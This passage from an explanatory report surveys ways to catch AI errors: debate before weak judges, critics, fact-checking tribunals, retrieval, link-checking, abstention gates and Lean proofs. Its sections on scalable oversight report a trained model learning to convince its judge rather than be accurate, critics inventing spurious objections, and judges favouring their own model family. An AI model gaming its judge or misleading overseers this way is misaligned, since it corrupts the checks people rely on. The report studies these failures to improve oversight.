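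Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than disagreement. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests with probes, disagreement exposed only about two fifths of the more accurate model's errors. When they used the models' yes-or-no answers instead, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false on three of the datasets, but fewer than 3% were false on a set of simple factual statements.

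## Does a separate reviewer or judge catch more errors?

In the debates described so far, all the agents have the same job and a program counts their final answers. In other designs, one part writes an answer or argues for it, and another part decides whether to accept it. This could help if judging an answer is easier than producing one, or if the arguments give the judge information it lacked.

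### Is a lie easier to refute than to defend?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems debate before a human judge. Each system answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. Training rewards each system only for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best way to win.

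In one of their examples, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can settle the dispute by checking Bob's answer, without comparing the two places' beaches and temperatures.

The same method works on problems far too large for the judge. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below one million, and Bob says her count is wrong. She must then state how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. After about 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

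Irving and colleagues prove that if the debaters are perfect, a judge with limited computing time could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. With only one debater, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

The proof assumes that the debaters always find the best argument and that the judge never gets the final point wrong. Debate also needs some evidence that debaters can't fake. In the paper's one experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw nothing else. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

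### Judges who cannot read the text

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. Each debater argued for one of two answers to a question about the story, and a tool marked every quotation that matched the text. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions.

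| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

Selecting the most persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single consultant. This is encouraging for the central claim, because persuasive skill helped the honest side more. But a model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story, compared with 76% through debate.

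Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to nine tasks. When judges couldn't see the relevant article, debate again helped all but the weakest, but every judge did best when it could read the article. On tasks such as mathematics, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate than answering directly, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also the debater, did worse.

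This is probably because debate helped mainly by giving the judge evidence. A judge who hasn't read the story is close to guessing, and each debater has an incentive to quote the passage that hurts its opponent's case. When the judge already has all the evidence, the debaters can add only reasoning, and a weak judge may not be able to tell good reasoning from bad.

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy was easy to beat because half of the consultants were told to defend the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many human judges went wrong in such tests because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In practice, a model usually argues for the answer it would choose itself. When Kenton and colleagues looked at cases of that kind, judges rejected wrong answers much more often after a debate than after a consultancy, but they also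 rejected more right ones. The strong model had chosen correctly on 84% of the questions without an article, so rejecting a slightly larger share of its right answers could cancel the benefit of rejecting a much larger share of its wrong ones.

### When does a critic help a judge who sees everything?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed the requirement to argue for an assigned side. One model writes a solution, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The table compares this with a judge given only the writer's defence. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot do well by accepting every solution.

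| Writer and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The gain for Qwen3.5 122B fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

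The three successful critics were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but the two unsuccessful critics were not. Judges paired with the unsuccessful critics also tended to summarise the objection instead of checking it. The share of gpt-oss 20B's correct verdicts that involved independent checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

This explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, but it rests on only five pairs of models. In the successful pairs, the judge scored within three points of the critic's own score, so a developer who only wants accurate verdicts could drop the judge and use the critic's opinion directly. The judge is still useful if nobody can trust the critic, for instance because it might be deceptive.

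Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. On the programming tasks, debate still outperformed consultancy when a second consultant was added, so extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Elasky and colleagues didn't run that comparison on the visual puzzles.

Weak judges may do better with a cooperative exchange between models than with an adversarial one. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models resolved their disagreement step by step before the judge decided. The weakest judge scored 6.3% higher with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges scored 3.7% and 2.8% lower.

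### People and models as judges

Most of these studies use a weak model in place of a human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both humans and weak models as judges. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technical subject, such as American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general subject, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

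Debate raised the share of people who chose correctly from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final score is still only slightly better than a coin toss. The debaters had no source text to take checked quotations from, which may be why the score is so far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues' human judges reached.

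Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a drop that could be due to chance), and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate may help less when the judge can already answer most of the questions.

Panels of human judges did best when they voted without discussion. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Requiring panels of identical models to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

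### Arguments too long to check

In the example about primes, Bob can calculate which half of the range Alice got wrong. In other disputes, he may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the error. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into many hard ones. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in debate experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

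The 2018 theory avoided the problem by giving the honest debater unrealistic computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be too long for any AI to produce, even when a version another AI could check is short.

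*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has the critic estimate probabilities instead of having to find a false claim. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and the critic, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and state whether it is too high or too low. If she can't find a mistake in Bob's estimates, Bob wins.

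Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and all of them must hold. If Bob thinks each step has a 99% chance of holding and the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of holding. Bob can therefore cast doubt on the conclusion without knowing where the error is.

The method also rejects some correct arguments. If the right probability for each step is 99.99%, the whole argument holds with a probability of 99%, but Alice may be unable to show that Bob's estimate of 99% for each step is too low. The proof therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her conclusion does not depend on such small differences. An honest Bob can beat a false argument on average without this condition, so the method errs towards rejecting claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, and the result remains theoretical.

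### A critic during training

A weak judge is a bigger problem in training than in a single test, because the model being trained can learn what the judge overlooks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the trained model became better at convincing the judge while its answers became less accurate. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

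Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training against the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak as training continued. This is more useful than the higher peak because developers can't tell when to stop training in subjects with no answer key, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long.

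### A tribunal with a blind auditor

The judges above read free-form arguments. A system can restrict them to quotations and leave the final decision to a fixed rule. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, call their version a Tribunal. It receives a claim and a packet of usually eight passages, and it cannot search for more:

1. An advocate looks for the strongest case for or against the claim, and a challenger looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Neither sees the other's work. Each proposes findings, which consist of quotations and a statement that they support or refute the claim.
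2. A program deletes any quotation that does not appear word for word in the cited passage.
3. An auditor reads the surviving quotations without knowing who proposed them or what they are supposed to show. It decides whether they establish the claim, contradict it or do neither.
4. The program admits a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's and the finding passes further rules, such as one on the dates of statistics.
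5. If all the admitted findings support the claim, the verdict is "supported". If they all refute it, the verdict is "refuted". Findings on both sides give "conflicting evidence", and if there are none the Tribunal abstains. A last model call writes the explanation but cannot change the verdict.

Step 2 would have removed the invented quotations from *Varghese*, because no real passage contains them. Hiding the proposer's view in step 3 makes the reviewer less likely to defer to it. Pavlíček and colleagues cite evidence that a model judge tends to score closer to an earlier score it has seen, even when instructed to ignore it.

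The test used 300 real claims from professional fact-checks. The evidence was insufficient for 45 of them and conflicting for another 45. All methods read the same packets, which mixed relevant evidence with passages about other claims. The judges were Qwen 3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. An abstention counted as right only if the evidence was insufficient. A definite verdict here means any answer other than "not enough information". The counts of right and wrong definite verdicts are calculated from the published results.

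| Method | Right, of 300 | Definite and right | Definite and wrong | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 9B judge | 186 | 153 | 50 | 3,754 |
| One 27B judge | 156 | 118 | 28 | 3,824 |
| Vote of five by the 9B judge | 196 | 163 | 49 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 164 | 130 | 36 | 17,244 |
| 9B judge, overruled by the Tribunal's verdicts | 195 | – | – | about 21,000 |

Six versions of the Tribunal, with different models in the roles, got between 153 and 164 claims right on their own. When the 9B Tribunal was used to overrule the 9B judge, it corrected 16 verdicts and made 7 correct ones wrong. This brought the total to 195 claims right, one fewer than the vote of five, at a similar cost. Both gains over the single judge are small, given that changing the order of the passages and voting altered the result on 8% of the claims.

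### Which method wins depends on the price of an error

The Tribunal lost to the single judge mostly because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge got right. The 27B judge lost for a similar reason. For example, one claim named two men who had received eight months in prison for throwing bacon at a mosque, but the passage described the crime and the sentence without giving the names. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had, while the 27B judge labelled it "not enough information". Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the instructions with the 9B model, which may have favoured it.

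A count of right answers treats abstaining on a decidable claim the same as giving a wrong verdict. The ranking can change under Kalai and colleagues' rule, which deducts points for wrong answers and gives zero for abstaining. With a one-point deduction, the vote of five scores 114, the 9B judge 103, the Tribunal 94 and the 27B judge 90. With a three-point deduction, the 27B judge leads with 34, followed by the Tribunal with 22, the vote with 16 and the 9B judge with 3. The cautious 27B judge is therefore the better choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid false verdicts, and it also uses far fewer tokens than the Tribunal.

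Some of the Tribunal's abstentions were needless. One claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's GDP, but the packet contained three figures between 8% and 11%. Every version of the Tribunal abstained. In one hearing, both proposers and the auditor agreed that the figures refuted the claim, but a rule blocked the finding because the claim didn't specify a time period.

The Tribunal also gave verdicts that it should have withheld. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims, the 9B Tribunal still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims. One of these claims was that a year of veganism saves 365 animals. To refute it, both proposers quoted an unrelated passage that mentioned a prank website called React 365. The auditor agreed, and the program returned "refuted". The quotation was real, so the check in step 2 could not catch the mistake.

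The choice of auditor affected the verdicts most. Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same verdict on 85% to 95% of the claims, whichever models proposed the findings. Using an auditor from a different company did not make the verdicts more independent of the judge. This fits the evidence on correlated errors, in which the 27B Qwen judge and Google's Gemma made more similar mistakes than the two sizes of Qwen did.

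### Critique and Council

In March 2026, Microsoft added a reviewer to Researcher, a tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches the web and a company's files and writes long reports. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes two new modes that combine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In Critique, one model plans the work, searches and writes a draft. A second model then checks the sources, looks for gaps, requires a precise citation for every key claim and produces an improved report.

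Microsoft compared Critique with the single-model version of Researcher on 100 research tasks, with five runs each. Critique scored 2.58 points higher on factual accuracy, 3.33 higher on breadth and depth of analysis, and 3.04 higher on presentation. Random variation is very unlikely to explain these gains. But they are rubric scores, so they don't measure how many false statements the reviewer removed.

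The post gives no figures for the extra computation, and a reader's question in the comments about token counts has no answer there. The increase could be considerable, because the second model has to read a long draft and write a new version. An equal-computation comparison would let the single model revise its own draft. Without one, we can't tell whether the 2.58-point gain came from using a different model as the reviewer or whether any second pass would have helped as much.

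The grader was also a model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which Microsoft chose as the strictest of three that the benchmark's creators had tested. A strict grader can still miss the same errors as the systems it grades. It may also give higher scores to the tidier writing that a reviewer produces, although the test scored presentation separately.

Council leaves the decision to the user. A GPT model and a Claude model each write a full report, and a third model summarises where they agree and differ. Both original reports remain available, according to Microsoft's user guide, so the user can still see the initial disagreement, which a debate can hide. The announcement includes no accuracy results for Council.

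### False alarms and favouritism

A reviewer can also object to true claims. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, five of them false. A reviewer that catches four of the five and wrongly objects to 5% of the true claims will raise about nine objections, more than half of them mistaken. If the system deletes everything the reviewer objects to, the report loses about five true claims along with the four false ones.

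How often this happens depends on the critic's incentives. Elasky and colleagues' critics were free to agree with the writer, and most of their mistakes were failures to object to wrong solutions. A critic rewarded only when the judge rejects an answer has a reason to invent faults. In early runs of the training experiment with Gemini, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for legitimate objections. They report that critics trained by Wells and colleagues in a similar experiment misled the judge with spurious criticism.

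Judges make mistakes even when they are given the right answer. Laddha and colleagues had 16 small models mark answers using a reference answer for each question, and the best model was right 89.55% of the time. Debate among the judges lowered accuracy in every configuration the researchers tried.

Reviewers may also favour text like their own. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng in which models preferred their own summaries. They also cite Goel and colleagues, who found that a judge gives a model higher marks the more its mistakes resemble the judge's own. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, and suspected that the judges favoured models from their own family.

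This makes Microsoft's result harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 graded reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had written and revised, and Microsoft did not state which model wrote and which revised. A preference for OpenAI's style could have raised or lowered Critique's score. People could check for this preference by grading a sample of the reports without knowing which system produced them.

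## What do search, tools and formal checkers add?

Models that debate each other can only use what is in their weights and prompts. A search engine can supply a document that was missing from the training text, and a calculator or proof checker applies a test whose result doesn't depend on how plausible an answer sounds. These tools can therefore correct errors that all the models in a debate share. How often they do depends on whether a suitable document or test exists and what the model does with the result.

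### Retrieval, step by step

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, describe retrieval as replacing a closed-book exam with an open-book one. Without documents, a model asked when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education* has to rely on its weights. With retrieval, the system looks up the case first:

1. **Query.** The system turns the user's question into a search query.
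2. **Search.** A search engine compares the query with a collection of documents. It may match words, or it may convert the texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings.
3. **Selection.** The system copies the best matches, usually a handful of passages, into the model's context window.
4. **Answer.** The model writes an answer from the question and the passages, with citations.

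The simplest systems go through these steps once. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, contrast them with agentic retrieval, in which the model reads the results and decides whether to search again. Some questions need more than one search. To find out where the judge in a case studied, a system first has to find the judge's name, and a single search on the original question may miss the page about the judge's education. But when there are more searches, an early mistake can misdirect more of the later steps.

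### Where each step fails

A false assumption in the user's question can lead to errors. Magesh and colleagues asked a legal research tool a question that wrongly assumed Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. The tool didn't correct the mistake and added false information about the case.

A search may also find nothing relevant, or find passages that only look relevant. Two court decisions can use almost the same words but come from different jurisdictions, or from before and after a change in the law. A search engine that ranks passages by similarity of text may rank the one that doesn't apply just as high as the one that does.

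Relevant passages may still lack necessary information. A passage might name the treaty that governs a claim without giving the time limit, and a system that searches only once can't look for it. Selecting more passages reduces this risk, but models often overlook material in the middle of a long input.

The sources may be wrong, out of date or in conflict. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real decision that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

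Finally, a model given good passages can still make claims they don't support. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) analysed 5,767 answers that six older models had written with passages provided. Human annotators had found unsupported or contradictory material in 29.6% of the answers. The rate ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model. One model answered a question about an error message with advice about a SIM card, which none of the passages mentioned.

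Shen also tested an automatic check that used embeddings to measure how closely each sentence of an answer resembled the passages. It ranked a hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a sound one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One of GPT-4's hallucinated answers, about cleaning a laptop keyboard, got a perfect score because its wording closely followed the passages. A false claim can resemble its source in everything but one detail, so similarity is a poor test of whether the source supports the claim.

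### Legal research tools in 2024

ChatGPT had named Westlaw and LexisNexis as its sources for *Varghese*. The companies behind them later sold research tools that combined a language model with their own databases, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero".

Magesh and colleagues tested three legal retrieval tools with more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, refused to answer or answered incompletely more than 60% of the time.

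Some of the failures still resembled ordinary hallucination. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, even though it could look up the rules. The researchers wrote the questions partly to expose weaknesses, so the study's error rates do not represent ordinary legal work. The products have also changed since. LLRX (2026), an online journal about legal research, advises reading the study with caution because it appears to have tested older versions. The study is best treated as evidence that access to a good database was not enough to prevent these errors in 2024.

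### Do the cited pages exist?

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web links that ten commercial systems with web search gave as references. They classed a dead link as stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had a copy of the page, and as hallucinated if it did not.

Hallucinated links made up 3% to 13% of the total, depending on the system, and dead links of both kinds made up 5% to 18%. These are five of the ten systems:

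| System | Links checked | Dead | Dead and never archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Deep-research agents run many searches and write long reports. The two in the audit hallucinated 10.7% of their links overall, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with search. Google's agent accounts for the whole difference, since OpenAI's did better than the average ordinary model. So the audit doesn't show that deep research makes references less reliable in general.

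For four of OpenAI's ordinary models, none of the dead links had an archived copy. This suggests that the models generated those addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results, though each sample had fewer than 40 dead links. The archive is also incomplete, so some of the "hallucinated" pages may once have existed.

Models without search do much worse. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for scholarly references and could not confirm between 11.4% and 56.8% of them. The two audits covered different models and different kinds of reference, so the gap only roughly indicates how much search helps. Naser also found that 95.6% of the references given by at least three models were real. Agreement can therefore filter out invented references without a search, but it probably favours famous works.

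### What link-checking corrected

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works, and let them replace dead links before finishing. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These figures leave out the 10% to 20% of links that the tool could not classify, often because a site blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds for each model, the true rate of dead links after checking was between about 1% and 3%, which is still a large improvement.

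A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, in one case through 14 rounds of correction. A developer can have a program delete the rejected links, so that the result doesn't depend on the model removing them.

A working link shows that a page exists, but the page may not support the claim. Rao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark on which the best deep-research system scored just 65% for citation quality. Even when a page does support the claim, the model may not have used it to produce the answer.

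### *Varghese* in a system with search

If Schwartz had used a system connected to a complete legal database, a search for decisions about bankruptcy and the Montreal Convention's time limit could not have returned *Varghese*. The model might still have invented the case while writing the answer, because basic retrieval doesn't restrict what a model may cite. A program can add that restriction by rejecting any citation to a document that wasn't retrieved. Rao and colleagues suggest the same rule for web links.

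This rule, along with a check that each quotation appears in the decision, would have kept *Varghese* and its false quotations from reaching the court. The system could still cite a real decision about a different treaty, or one that a higher court had overturned. If no decision supported the client, the system should report that it found none. A prompt such as "show me more cases" makes the model more likely to offer a weak match instead.

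Link-checking on the open web is a much weaker safeguard. The judge's opinion sanctioning the lawyers is a real document that discusses the invented *Varghese* ruling at length, so a model could cite the opinion as the source of that ruling and the link would pass.

### Blocking answers that lack evidence

An abstention gate is a part that withholds an answer when it finds too little support for it. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built one that combines three scores between 0 and 1:

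- A is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the most common one.
- P is how similar the answer remains when the system rephrases the question.
- C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text.

The gate then calculates a support deficit and blocks the answer if the result is above 0.55:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

Hintsanen tested it on 50 questions, ten of which had an answer in the supplied text. For the other 40, the text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, and the system was supposed to abstain. The table gives the share of all 50 questions on which each model hallucinated, nearly always by answering when it should have abstained.

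| Model | No safeguard | Told to abstain | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The gate's main weakness was conflicting sources. When two passages contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini usually picked one and repeated it consistently, and the gate let through seven of these ten answers. The lowest values Hintsanen reports for such cases are A = 0.67, P = 0.46 and C = 0.26. An answer with all three would have a deficit of 0.54 and just pass. An answer scores higher if it is stable and reuses words from the text, and an answer taken from one side of a dispute can meet both criteria.

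The needless refusals came from the instruction to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. With that instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each declined to answer one of the ten answerable questions, while the gate alone blocked none. The 10% refusal rate is very uncertain because it comes from one question per model.

The results only weakly support Hintsanen's conclusion that the two safeguards work best together. Adding the gate to the instruction changed nothing for two of the models and prevented one bad answer for the third. The gate also needs at least four answers to each question.

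The gate was more useful in a second test, which had 100 questions and no supplied text. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction to abstain on only 62 of them, whereas the gate blocked all 100 of its answers. But this test counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true, so a gate that blocks everything without a document would get a perfect score. Such a gate would also block correct answers to simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. That strictness might suit a legal research tool but would make a general chatbot tiresome to use.

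### What a proof checker guarantees

A short program can check some answers without consulting any documents. For example, it can calculate whether a lawsuit was filed more than two years after a flight, the limit under the Montreal Convention. The result is reliable if the model enters the right dates, but the program can't determine whether the airline's bankruptcy paused the time limit.

Formal checkers apply this kind of test to whole arguments. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) introduces Lean, the checker most popular among mathematicians, as a programming language for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows, by fixed rules, from Lean's axioms and theorems it has already accepted. A proof fails if it cites a theorem that isn't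 in the library, so one with an invented reference like *Varghese* can't pass.

This is a far stronger guarantee than a reviewer's approval, because persuasive writing has no effect on the kernel. But the kernel is software and can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, mentions one discovered this year. Running several independently written kernels can reduce the risk. According to Lean's website (2026), disagreements between kernels expose bugs that no kernel would catch alone.

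Lean can't check whether the code states the theorem its author had in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem is that, for positive whole numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, though it would reject any attempt to prove it.

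A mistake that makes the statement true but easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone adds the condition that c is smaller than a. Then cⁿ is smaller than aⁿ, so it can't equal aⁿ + bⁿ, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. The proof would be correct but irrelevant to Fermat's problem. Lean can't detect the mistake because the intended theorem is in the mathematician's paper, not in the code.

A specialist can spot such a mistake in two lines of code, but stating a modern theorem may take far more. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Running the checker can also require a powerful computer. To check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the same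 author needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised Lean versions of many of the proofs, and about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. The company withdrew three papers a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

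None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, according to Xena, so their withdrawal isn't evidence against formal checking. If anything it supports formal checking, because a step with the wrong sign wouldn't normally follow from the step before, and Lean's kernel would have rejected it. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", in a notice quoted by *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release. Three withdrawals among roughly 400 unformalised papers don't give an error rate, since nobody had checked all the others.

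A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary from partway through. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" might easily assume it did.

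The same question arose in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one. The papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which that proof does not cover.

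### Which questions have a source or a checker?

These parts work best where a complete record or an exact test exists, and many everyday questions have neither.

| Question | Source or checker | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Does this court decision exist? | A legal database | Whether it supports the argument |
| What is 17% of 2,340? | A calculator | Whether this was the right sum to do |
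| Is this proof valid? | Lean, once someone has written it as code | Whether the code states the intended theorem |
| Does this summary match the article? | The article | Changes of meaning that a comparison of wording misses |
| How do doctors treat this illness? | Clinical guidelines | Whether they are current and fit the patient |
| When is this private person's birthday? | Often no public source | The whole answer |
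| How will a court rule on a new point of law? | None | The whole answer |

The coverage of formal checkers is growing fastest in mathematics. Taylor reports that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now get help checking a paper in Lean. Most everyday claims are much harder to write as formal statements. "This drug is safe for my mother" depends on her other medicines, her kidneys and how much risk she will accept, and no checker can confirm that a formal version captures all of these factors.

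Search covers more subjects, but unevenly. In a larger part of Rao and colleagues' audit, 4.0% of the links Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave for mathematics questions were dead, compared with 17.4% for health care and medicine. Medical sources are abundant, so the problem there is less a lack of documents than finding a page that is real, current and relevant to the question.

A database search can only partly answer Schwartz's underlying question, whether an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. It can show which courts have considered the question and what they decided. If the courts disagree or none has ruled, no search can find the answer, and the most useful output would be any real decisions on each side with a statement that the law is unsettled.

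## Does dividing a task into small steps reduce errors?

A database can confirm that a court decision exists, but writing a legal brief takes many steps, each building on the earlier ones. Small error rates compound quickly. If a task has 100 steps and each is 99% reliable, all of them succeed only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Dividing the work doesn't improve this figure by itself. It does let a system check each step before the next one begins.

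### Voting on every step

One way to check a step is to have a model repeat it until one answer leads every other by k votes. If k is 3 and the votes run right, wrong, right, right, right, the count is 4 to 1 and the voting stops. When a single call is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This is because swapping "right" and "wrong" throughout any run of votes that the right answer wins gives a run that the wrong answer wins. The winner always leads by k votes, so the swapped run is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as the original.

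With p = 0.9 and k = 3, this ratio is 1/729, and voting gives the right answer about 99.9% of the time. A 100-step task would then succeed 87% of the time, compared with 0.003% without voting, and would use fewer than four calls per step on average. Raising k by one divides each step's error rate by about nine, so even very long tasks need only a small lead.

The formula assumes that the votes are independent and that the right answer is more likely than any single wrong answer. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong one has 60%, the vote is right only 23% of the time, and a larger k lowers that rate further.

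Voting also works best on short answers because they are more likely to match. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and writes out 1,000 steps at once, gets them all right in about one of every 23,000 attempts.

### A million moves without an error

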